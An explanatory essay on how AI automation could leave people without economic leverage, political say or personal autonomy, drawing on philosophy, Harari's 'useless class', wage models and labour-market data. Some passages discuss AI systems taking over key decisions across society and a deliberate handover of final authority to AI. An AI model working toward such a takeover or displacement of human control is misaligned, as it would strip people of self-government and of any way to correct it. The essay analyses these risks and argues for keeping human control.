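# Human Autonomy and the Risk of Making Ourselves Irrelevant

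## What it means to lose relevance or autonomy

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change how much ordinary people matter to economies and governments, and how much control they have over their own lives. If machines do most of the work, employers and states will need fewer people, and those they don't need will have little bargaining power. If machines also make most of the decisions, people may lose the habit or the means of deciding for themselves. People could bring about both losses without a hostile machine or a lost war, either through many small acts of convenience or by deliberately putting machines in charge.

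This worry predates the technology. In 1954 the French sociologist Jacques Ellul warned that standard, efficient methods would leave people unable to do things any other way. Gardels's *Post-Anthropocene Humanism* recounts the social critic Ivan Illich's fear that people would lose the ability to function outside the systems meant to serve them. The best-known modern version comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Homo Deus* came out in English in 2016.

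### A town that lacks nothing

In an imaginary town of 20,000 people, automated farms and kitchens provide the food, machines build and repair the houses, and software makes films and games to each person's taste. Every household gets a monthly payment. A company on another continent owns the machinery, and AI systems run it. Nobody in the town operates any of it or could restart it if it stopped. Some people regard something like this as a goal. As Hedges's guest in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore attributes the promise of "endless abundance and no labor" to a small Silicon Valley elite.

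The residents of this town have an income but no leverage, which is the power people have because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent. If they went on strike, nothing would stop. No army needs them as soldiers, no government needs their taxes, and the company can carry on without their consent. People become irrelevant when they lose their leverage, even if someone looks after them well, so these comfortable residents are as irrelevant as refugees in a camp.

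Personal autonomy means directing one's own life by reasons and values one would endorse on reflection. Collective self-government is a population's power to set and change the rules and aims of its society. If a town's council can set the date of the summer fair but cannot decide what the farms grow, who gets a house, or whether the town should live this way at all, the town has lost most of its collective self-government. A resident of that town who spends her days raising children and restoring an old boat, because she has thought about it and stands by her choice, still has personal autonomy.

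People can lose their income, bargaining power, political say or personal autonomy while keeping the other three. Coal miners two months into a strike have no wages, but the owners still need them, they know what they want, and they can vote out their mayor. A foreign surgeon in an absolute monarchy may earn a great deal, be hard to replace and live privately as she thinks right, but have no say over the law. An engineer in a working democracy may let an app pick his clothes, friends and opinions without asking whether he agrees with it. He has then lost most of his personal autonomy, though he keeps his salary, bargaining power and vote.

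The town's residents could lose their leverage and still keep the other goods. Suppose they own the machinery through a trust, and a charter lets them vote on what it does. Nobody outside needs them for anything, but they have an income, decide for themselves how to live, and govern themselves. This arrangement would last only as long as stronger parties were willing to honour the charter, because the residents could do little to anyone who broke it. So leverage is separable from the other goods, but it also protects them. Personal autonomy and self-government depend on each other too. If every voter were like the engineer, the town's elections would record the app's recommendations.

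The residents reached this position by delegation, which means letting a person or system decide or act for them, with or without a way to take the task back. Delegation is ordinary and mostly harmless. Airline passengers delegate to pilots, and clients to lawyers whom they can dismiss. The town's delegation is different because the residents cannot take the tasks back. The philosopher Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, describes a small case of the same kind. Google displayed the wrong university beside her name. She sent proof of the right one through an online form several times and got the same automatic refusal each time. The error disappeared only after she persuaded a person at a former publisher to correct an old web page.

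### Self-rule, from Kant to Frankfurt

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. In 1785, Immanuel Kant defined autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". Its opposite is heteronomy, where the will takes its law from something outside itself. Kant thought that without autonomy a person would have only "the freedom of a turnspit", a roasting spit that turns on its own once someone has wound it up. He also based human dignity and responsibility on autonomy, since we don't hold a machine responsible for its movements.

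Kant wrote about moral autonomy, the capacity to impose an objective moral law on oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes this from personal autonomy, a broader trait that people can show in any part of life. Two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, contributed most to the idea of personal autonomy.

Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by that want. In Frankfurt's 1971 account, as Whittingham summarises it in a thesis critical of the approach, an act is autonomous when it conforms to the person's higher-order volitions, their wishes about which desires should move them. An addict who takes the drug against such a wish does not act autonomously. Whittingham objects that theories of this type put one privileged part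 of the self in command. Frankfurt himself was writing about free will, and later philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

Dworkin at first required, for autonomy, that people identify with the desires they act on. He later dropped that requirement and emphasized the capacity to ask whether one identifies with them. The revision matters for delegation. Two residents of the town might both follow a daily schedule that an AI assistant writes for them. One has considered the arrangement, finds it suits her, and could reconsider it next week. The other has followed it for so long that he no longer thinks to question it and would not know how to answer if he did. Although their days look the same, on Dworkin's revised view she may still be autonomous and he has lost something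 essential. This suggests that whether people can still question their delegation matters more than how many decisions they delegate.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who reflects carefully and then chooses total obedience is still autonomous. Reath (1998) writes in *Autonomy, ethical* that some accounts put no limits on the values an autonomous person may hold, as long as the person accepts them on their own. Others require an ability to revise one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones, and would count a person whose values plainly damage their own fulfilment as lacking autonomy. Someone who sincerely wants a machine to run her life is autonomous on the first kind of account but may not be on the second. Whether people can freely give up their autonomy therefore depends largely on which kind of account is right.

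### Harari's "useless class"

Harari's argument is mainly about leverage. He set out much of it in a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the website Edge. He distinguishes intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to have experiences. Until recently, he argues, anything intelligent was also conscious, so anyone who wanted a problem solved needed a conscious being to solve it. Computers can now solve problems without being conscious. Harari said that a taxi driver can do countless things a self-driving car cannot, but the passenger only wants to get from one place to another quickly and cheaply. Armies and economies likewise need only the intelligence, not the rest of the person.

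Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, adds that specialisation has made people easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and dress wounds, while a robot cardiologist needs a much narrower set of skills. He supports this by arguing that organisms are algorithms and that the result of a calculation doesn't depend on the material it runs in, so there is no reason to think that living algorithms can do things which machines never will.

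That general argument assumes that a person is an algorithm, which many philosophers would deny. The economic claim doesn't need this assumption, because an employer who buys a diagnosis cares whether it is correct, not what the thing producing it is made of or whether it feels anything. The general argument also doesn't show that machines will do any particular job soon, or at a lower price than people.

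Harari argues that the need for large numbers of people is ending, beginning with armies. In a lecture, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he said that the best armies no longer rely on millions of ordinary recruits and depend increasingly on small professional forces, drones and cyber warfare, so that "most humans already in 2017 are useless" to the military. This was premature. Russia called up some 300,000 reservists in 2022 for its war in Ukraine, and both sides have lost infantry on a scale he thought was over, even as drones spread. He expected the civilian economy to follow a few decades later. He answers the objection that new kinds of work will appear, as they always have, by saying that new jobs help only if people do them better than machines. People who can't would form what he calls the "useless class", unemployable as well as unemployed.

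Harari argues that twentieth-century states built schools, hospitals and sewers for everyone because they needed healthy, literate soldiers and workers. His examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Because kindness is not a plausible motive for either regime, these examples show that need can be a sufficient reason, but they don't show that other states had no other reason. Harari concedes as much in the same lecture when he says he is not so worried about the Swedes, whose welfare tradition would probably lead their government to tax the big companies and pay everyone a basic income. He is worried about textile workers in Bangladesh, since he sees no prospect of the United States taxing Google and Amazon to support them. His account therefore implies that institutions and habits of solidarity can outlast people's usefulness, at least for a while and within a country's borders.

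Harari concludes from these claims that elites and states will lose their incentive to invest in the mass of people, and that the mass of people will lose the power to force them to. Kahneman countered that people without work can still kill. Harari replied, "Once you are superfluous, you don't have power", and pointed to the peasant risings of the Middle Ages, all of which he said failed. The example does not quite fit, because medieval peasants grew nearly all the food and lords could not do without them. The peasants were weak because they lacked arms and organisation. So being useful gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them and survive the response. The mass power of the last two centuries therefore looks even more fragile than it does in Harari's account, since it depended on several conditions at once. Harari himself calls democracies "blips in history"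 in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018).

Evidence could settle whether machines can do the work without consciousness, whether armies and firms will stop needing large numbers of people, why states looked after their populations, and whether they would go on doing so, though some of that evidence will arrive late. None of the answers would imply that a person nobody needs is worth less. Harari's wording sometimes conflates being needed with having worth, as when he asks what is "so sacred about useless bums" who spend their days in virtual reality. The review of *Homo Deus* (2016) in the magazine *spiked* objects that human life is precious because of human consciousness and the ability to think abstractly and imagine ends in advance, not because humans are powerful.

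Harari's critic is right that people have value whether or not they are useful, but Harari's warning still holds. He needs only the prediction that the practical support for valuing each person will weaken. That prediction is alarming because of the moral premise he and his critic share, since someone who equated worth with usefulness would see no loss.

Harari does not expect the useless class to starve, because the technology that displaces people will probably make it possible to feed them. He guesses that they will fill their time with drugs and computer games, which is more or less life in the imaginary town. He also makes a separate argument about authority. He told a Carnegie Council audience that people in the Middle Ages looked to God for guidance, that humanism then taught them to consult their own feelings, and that they are now learning to consult data, on the theory that Google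 or Amazon will come to know them better than they know themselves. This loss of personal autonomy could happen even to people who are fully employed.

### Loss without a conqueror

By late 2026, much of this was no longer speculation. Harari told a London audience in October 2026 that AI can now make decisions by itself and handles language better than people do (*Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, The Nerve, 2026). The essayist Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco expect that within months there will be an AI that improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

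Harari distinguishes such systems from earlier technology because they are agents. A knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, but an AI weapon on a drone could decide which building to hit. Because people can delegate decisions to an agent, they could lose relevance or autonomy without an enemy taking it from them.

People could lose relevance or autonomy gradually, through many small choices, without anyone choosing the overall result. In *AI may not take over the world*, Hochman (2026) argues that the most plausible danger is that people surrender privacy, freedom and judgement bit by bit because AI keeps giving better-looking answers. Chiodo suspects that people also defer to machines to avoid responsibility. Her university kept using software to assess its staff's publications even though the software, trained mostly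 on scientific and technical articles, misjudged work in the humanities. This saved time, but she thinks it also gave people a convenient scapegoat for the verdicts. Her account is credible, though it rests on personal experience.

Unlike drift, competition can push people to hand over control even when they see exactly where it leads and dislike it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision can lose to one that does not. States face the same pressure. Harari told Kahneman that the few countries that industrialised first in the nineteenth century subjugated the others, and predicted that whoever misses the next revolution will get no second chance. A government that believed him would automate regardless of what its citizens preferred. When drift and competition affect a whole society at once, some researchers call the result gradual disempowerment.

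The remaining way to lose autonomy is to give it up deliberately. Some people favour a handover, a planned transfer of final authority over society to AI systems. In practice, it is hard to tell whether people are choosing this outcome or are resigned to it. Teslo met an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would have preferred a different outcome, but that superintelligence, which he was helping to build, was something "which we cannot stop at this point". Harari thinks people are still in control and can stay in control if they decide well.

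These routes call for different remedies. A person who notices drift can change a habit. No single firm or country can opt out of competition without an agreement that binds its rivals. Those who oppose a deliberate choice have to argue against it or outvote its supporters.

In *Technical Difficulties*, a master's thesis at San Diego State University, the philosopher Gray (2020) argues that users, not machines, are to blame for their loss of autonomy because they voluntarily give it up in exchange for convenience. He illustrates this with two invented characters. Jack leaves his smartphone at home, runs into heavy traffic, and gets lost trying to find his own way to work. Jill, a housewife whose husband has lost his job, applies to be a receptionist but doesn't get the job because she cannot use a computer.

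Gray is persuasive about how the exchange happens, and his idea that each device becomes a layer of bedrock for the next explains why it is so hard to reverse. But his examples prove less than he wants. Jack has lost a skill and, for one morning, some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that governing oneself does not guarantee having more options, and Jack still knows where he wants to go and why. His dependence can lead to a loss of autonomy, but it is not one yet.

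Jill's case is harder to reconcile with the thesis because she gave nothing away. Other people adopted computers, employers came to expect them, and refusing became harder for her. Gray says that people use modern technology because they have to, which seems to conflict with his claim that they give up their autonomy willingly. The two statements are consistent only if "people" means the population as a whole, whose separate decisions create the pressure that each member then faces. In that sense the loss is self-inflicted, but those who lose most may have had little part in it. The Bangladeshi textile worker in Harari's lecture, for example, will not have chosen the machine that replaces her or been asked about it.

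## How human work could lose its market value

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important input to production, as farm horses had lost theirs when farmers bought tractors. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period the number of tractors rose from some 250,000 to 4.7 million. A tractor ploughed more land for each dollar and needed no feed over the winter.

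The number of horses grew as railways spread in the nineteenth century, because railways needed horses to haul freight to and from the stations. A horse dealer in 1900 could have cited decades of evidence that new machines create work for horses. That evidence was sound, but it stopped applying once machines could do this hauling too.

The usual reply to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so they could live on rents and dividends or elect a government that taxes the owners of the machines. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that ownership would protect people for long. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. The parallel is loose, since many landed families profited from coal and city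 rents, and Duvenaud admits that people might keep a small share permanently. Even if the reply is right, it shows only that people could keep an income, and their work could still lose its market value.

### One task at a time

Suppose a firm employs clerks at $25 an hour to check invoices, answer complaints and chase late payers. A software company then offers a program that checks invoices for $10 per hour of clerks' work saved. Clerks can no longer charge more than $10 an hour for checking invoices, because the firm could buy the program instead. This limit applies even if the firm never installs the program.

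The clerks move to handling complaints and chasing late payers. More of them compete for the remaining work, which pushes their pay down. But the firm's costs have fallen, so it may cut its prices, win customers and have more complaints to answer, which pushes their pay up. Over the past two centuries the upward effect has mostly been stronger, though not for every trade. Then a program is built that can answer complaints, and the clerks move again. This continues until they reach tasks that still need people or there are no tasks left to move to.

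Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt the common expectation that new kinds of work will keep appearing for people. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task a person can. They break jobs into pieces much smaller than those in a job description, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks lost, and argue that a new job only recombines old pieces. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. If machines can do every piece, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

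That conclusion also assumes that machines can combine the tasks they can do separately. A program that can do each of a clerk's tasks may still be unable to run the accounts department. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) treats this ability as a separate threshold. In a note on the essay, Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence at individual skills such as coding from coordination, the ability of AI agents to work together. He thinks the visible transformation may come from coordination, which most tests of AI do not yet track.

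### A two-cent wage

Economists have an older reason to doubt that people would run out of work. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, from 1817, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to make a product.

In a hypothetical economy with two goods, translations and drawings, a woman can produce 2 translations or 1 drawing in an hour, and a machine can produce 100 translations or 400 drawings. She gives up half a drawing for each translation she makes, while the machine's owner gives up 4. So she should translate, although the machine translates fifty times as fast. Both gain if they trade at 2 drawings per translation. She ends the hour with 4 drawings instead of the 1 she could have made herself, and the machine's owner gets 2 translations for 4 drawings instead of giving up 8 to produce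 them.

Now suppose that an hour of the machine costs $1. A translation from the machine then costs one cent, and nobody will pay the woman more than that for hers, so her wage cannot exceed two cents an hour. Ricardo's principle still holds. The drawing she could have made in that hour on her own would have sold for a quarter of a cent, so trade has made her up to eight times better off. But the principle implies only that trade will leave her no worse off than making everything herself, not that she will earn enough to pay the rent.

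Two cents might buy a lot if machines also cut the price of food and housing by the same proportion. But people would have to compete with machines for land, energy and anything else that machines use and cannot make much cheaper. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work in 1950, but their pasture had more valuable uses, and few horses could earn enough to cover their upkeep.

Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of the argument in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* On this view, even if AGI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, it might still find people worth trading with, because its time would always have other uses. That is a good argument that people would have work, but it doesn't establish how much the work would pay.

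### Two models of an economy that can automate everything

Korinek and Suh model the clerks' story mathematically. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. At any time, machines can do every task below some threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises over the years. For tasks below it, a unit of capital (broadly, machines) does exactly what a unit of labour does. The economy needs a mix of all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another.

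The table applies their production equation to an invented economy with three units of capital for each unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
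| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation helps workers until about half of all tasks are automated, because machines produce plenty of everything else and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. After that, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. When 75% of tasks are automated, so many people compete for the rest that some take work machines can also do, where a person is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital. The wage is then less than half its peak, although a quarter of all tasks still need people. So having some jobs that machines cannot do is not enough to protect wages.

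More capital can keep wages up for a while. If the invented economy builds up nine units of capital instead of three, the wage at 75% automation is 4 instead of 1, because labour is scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines can do everything, more capital no longer raises the wage, which stays at 1 in the invented economy.

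Whether it ends depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If there is no upper limit to complexity and enough tasks lie far out, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, which Korinek and Suh think plausible because the brain's computing power is finite, full automation arrives at some date and wages collapse. They simulate four scenarios:

- Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Output and wages both grow at about the pace rich countries have known for a century.
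- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is far faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- Machines can do everything within five years, and the same happens sooner.
- AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make people scarce again.

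In Korinek's later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), growth settles at 18% a year after wages collapse, while labour's share keeps shrinking. The model cannot show which scenario is correct, because the distribution of hard tasks is one of its assumptions. The 20-year and five-year timelines came from a 2023 guess by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that every kind of work people do will eventually be possible with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the world's stock of compute will grow without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods or doing science, is work that a growing economy must have more of, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which he tentatively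 suggests includes hospitality, the arts and the courts.

In Restrepo's model, compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. This seems to conflict with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should each specialise. Restrepo answers that compute keeps growing while human labour doesn't. If people alone grew the food while compute did everything else, the economy would soon have a vast amount of everything else and the same amount of food. It would do better to move some compute into farming. People could still farm, but their work would only add to what machines could produce.

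This determines the wage. A person's work is worth the compute it saves, so in the long run

wage = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker.

The wage stays above zero because compute always has other uses. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the formula gives, because someone would automate the work if they earned more. Labour's total income therefore has a limit, while the economy grows as fast as its compute, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of the computers.

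Restrepo's result describes the long-run limit, so it leaves open much of what could happen in the next thirty years. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all today's computers together can perform about 10²¹, and that the eventual total could reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the low estimate for the brain, eight billion people have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers, and compute would have to double thirteen times to match that. But a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would fall much earlier.

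Restrepo also finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before, because workers could always form a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two models have different starting points. In the table, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no machines at all, so it has collapsed only from the peak that partly automated machinery made possible. Restrepo's starting economy has workers but no machines, so wages have no such peak to fall from. Real wages today are somewhere between the no-machine level and the peak, and workers in a zone without AGI would need tractors and power stations to produce what they do now.

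The zone would also need land. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to bid for resources that the machines also use. He expects AGI to enlarge the supply of land and energy enough to limit the damage. Korinek and Suh find that such bottlenecks can make wages worse and stop growth. Neither side has measured how severe the bottlenecks would be, which largely determines whether the two-cent translator could afford food.

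Workers would still lose leverage even if Restrepo's optimism about wages is right. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Workers in his model can be richer than today's and still have no more leverage than the residents of the imaginary town.

In the nearer future, too, labour's share of income could fall without total pay falling. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, models the United States up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) emphasises that the economy in that scenario is also about 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Since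 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost the same total as they would have without AI. But nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so that total is shared among fewer people.

### Thirty dollars an hour, then eighteen cents

Under Restrepo's formula, if $30 of computing can replace an hour of a financial analyst's work, the analyst's wage is capped at roughly $30 an hour. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on standard AI tests (benchmarks) has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cap would fall to $2.31 after one year and $0.18 after two.

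The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025 a model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of ability falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices typically fall five- to tenfold a year. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the cap on the analyst's pay would fall to $6.38 an hour after one year, below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

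The example's weak point is its assumption that the cost of passing a test tracks the cost of replacing an hour's work. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy. One reader replied that real work also involves failed attempts, checks, and a person who signs off on the result, and that those costs fall more slowly. Another, the economist Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in cost is paid for by investors, since AI companies sell at a loss. If the companies had to cover their costs, the cap would be higher.

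If part of a job still needs a person, that part becomes a bottleneck, and automating the rest can raise or ruin the profession, depending on how much more of its product people would buy. Suppose machines take over all but six minutes of each hour of an analyst's work, and only a person can do what remains, perhaps questioning a client who is hiding something. One analyst can now produce as much as ten did. If the price of an analysis falls and customers want more than ten times as many, firms will need more analysts than before and may pay them better. If customers want only twice as many, firms will need a fifth of the analysts they had.

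In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that everyone will suddenly lose their jobs, but a weaker reason to expect human work to last, because removing bottlenecks is where AI companies can make the most money.

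The price of compute could also rise. The cap is the amount of compute needed to replace the analyst multiplied by the price of compute, and the 13-fold figure combines the two. If better software cut that amount 13-fold while a shortage tripled the price, the cap after a year would be $6.92 instead of $2.31. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI chips, to estimate how many AI agents the resulting chips could run. With today's most capable models, the agents could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

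Li and Bye do not know whether there will be enough demand for all those agents. If firms keep finding uses for AI, compute stays expensive, and so does human work. A glut would hurt the AI companies' investors and lower the cap on wages. Office workers whose jobs a machine can do therefore have some reason to hope that the AI boom continues.

Finally, some buyers want a human to do the work, as when people pay to watch human chess players decades after computers became unbeatable. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

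Restrepo is sceptical. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked "the human touch". These examples suit his argument because patients want above all to get better. They are less relevant to a funeral, a jury or a friend's wedding band, where much of what the guests or the defendant want is for people to do the work. No amount of compute can provide that, so his assumption that all work can be done with a finite amount of compute fails in these cases. How much of the economy such work could make up is unknown, and it depends on tastes that may change as people grow up with machines.

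Jobs that survive because people prefer human workers would give most of those who hold them less leverage than their pay suggests, because customers who prefer a human barista can still drink machine-made coffee during a strike. Judges and lawmakers are different because they also hold authority, so a society that reserved those posts for people would be protecting human authority as well as wages.

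### What the job figures show so far

The labour market has barely changed. Imas calls the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" given how fast AI agents have improved. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, discussed this at Harvard in September 2026, as Zhao Ying (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. American unemployment stood at 4.1%, low by historical standards, although he said the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months. McCrory's explanation is that firms have to reorganise first, because a large firm gets little from a capable model until it has sorted out its scattered data and given the model the background it needs. He also said that Anthropic's usage data suggest AI is making skilled people more productive more than it is replacing them, and that the main users are highly paid.

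The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022, even after they controlled for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

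*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study of the same year by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect of AI on pay or hours. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much, and an average over all ages could hide a fall among beginners.

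The finding about young workers has held up in part. Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory returned to it in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), using the US government's monthly household survey and a measure of exposure based partly on how people use Anthropic's models at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Both results can be true because a graduate who never gets a first job in programming may stay at university or take other work, and then does not count as unemployed.

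Two sets of American data suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, but the data don't establish that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily the year before, both of which could also have reduced hiring. Controlling for shocks to a whole firm doesn't rule out these explanations, because a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring juniors first.

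Stable wages and employment are also weak evidence against the models. In the table above, wages rise until machines can do about half of all tasks, so an economy heading for a collapse would look healthy at this stage. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. The Stanford study found the opposite among young workers, whose employment fell while their pay hardly changed, perhaps because a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled more easily than it can cut a salary.

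## How citizens could lose political leverage

Most governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so a fall in the value of work would also change what they need from their citizens. In one influential account, political rights result from bargaining, with rulers conceding rights when they need taxes, military service, work or good behaviour that people can withhold. If ordinary people got their rights this way, they may lose them once the state no longer needs what they provide.

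### What a refusal costs

Suppose the citizens of a country demand the vote, and the government would lose 20 units of money and power by granting it. If the government refuses, people will strike, stop paying taxes and refuse military service, and it will lose 50. It grants the vote because that is the smaller loss. A generation later, machines do most of the work and the fighting, and AI companies pay most of the taxes. The government would now lose only 5 if people refused to cooperate in the same ways. If they make another demand that would lose it 20, it will let them strike rather than agree. It may also reconsider whether to keep letting them vote.

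As with the medieval peasants, being needed is not enough. If the government had at first put the chance of people sticking together at only 30%, its expected loss from a refusal would have been 15, and it would have taken the risk.

People have reason to ask for the vote and not just for money, because a government can promise higher pensions during a strike and cut them once everyone is back at work. If people can vote, they can punish the government for this at the next election. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on how democracies arise and last, reports the view that extending the vote was rulers' most credible way to promise future benefits to the soldiers they needed.

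The example treats a government as one person who knows what it would gain or lose from each choice and cares about nothing else. Real governments misjudge their opponents, and their members compete with each other. Parties have sometimes extended the vote because they expected the new voters to support them. Some politicians think people are entitled to rights, and many officials obey the law without working out what they would gain by breaking it. The prediction that rights end when rulers no longer gain from granting them depends above all on how much influence such people have. If enough rulers have other motives, the example exaggerates the danger.

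### Taxes, soldiers and strikes

According to Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, historians most often explain the origin of medieval parliaments by the monarch's need to pay for wars. Kings asked assemblies for taxes, and the people who attended wanted something in return. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis thinks this gets the order wrong. In *Medieval Institutions*, she writes that taxes account for at most a third of the meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates-General before 1350. Parliament was also a court, and people wanted justice all the time, while kings needed taxes only when they had a war to pay for. She argues that Parliament became a regular institution because English kings were strong enough to make even great nobles attend. By her estimate, the crown had confiscated land from at least 44% of nobles before Parliament emerged.

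American colonists overthrew their government rather than trading taxes for representation, as Boucoyannis pointed out in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* (2013). Her work weakens the claim that taxpayers' leverage created parliaments, although the English Parliament did use its control of taxes against Charles I in the 1640s. It also suggests that institutions rulers build for their own purposes can later bind their successors.

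The evidence is better for soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, attributes the huge armies of the nineteenth century to railways, which could move and supply them. States needed ordinary men to fill these armies. Between 1817 and 2000, countries where some men still lacked the vote had roughly a 1.5% chance of extending it each year if they had no conscription, whether or not they were at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Conscription made no such difference to votes for women, whom states did not conscript. This fits the idea that men received the vote in return for service.

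Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and ended the property qualification for men's votes in 1918. David Lloyd George, prime minister in 1918, later wrote that the conscription law had made the country see the injustice of forcing millions of men to risk their lives for a policy they had no say in.

Conscription is only part of the explanation, because it had no detectable effect on democratic reforms other than votes for men. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody planned to send them to war. Men have also kept the vote since precision weapons made mass armies less useful in the late twentieth century. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has taken away their vote. But both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers. People can evidently keep the vote after losing one kind of leverage, but whether they would keep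 it after losing every kind is untested.

Strikes have won rights too, though not reliably. In April 1893, a general strike in Belgium led parliament within a week to grant all adult men the vote, with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. A second general strike in 1902 failed to end the extra votes.

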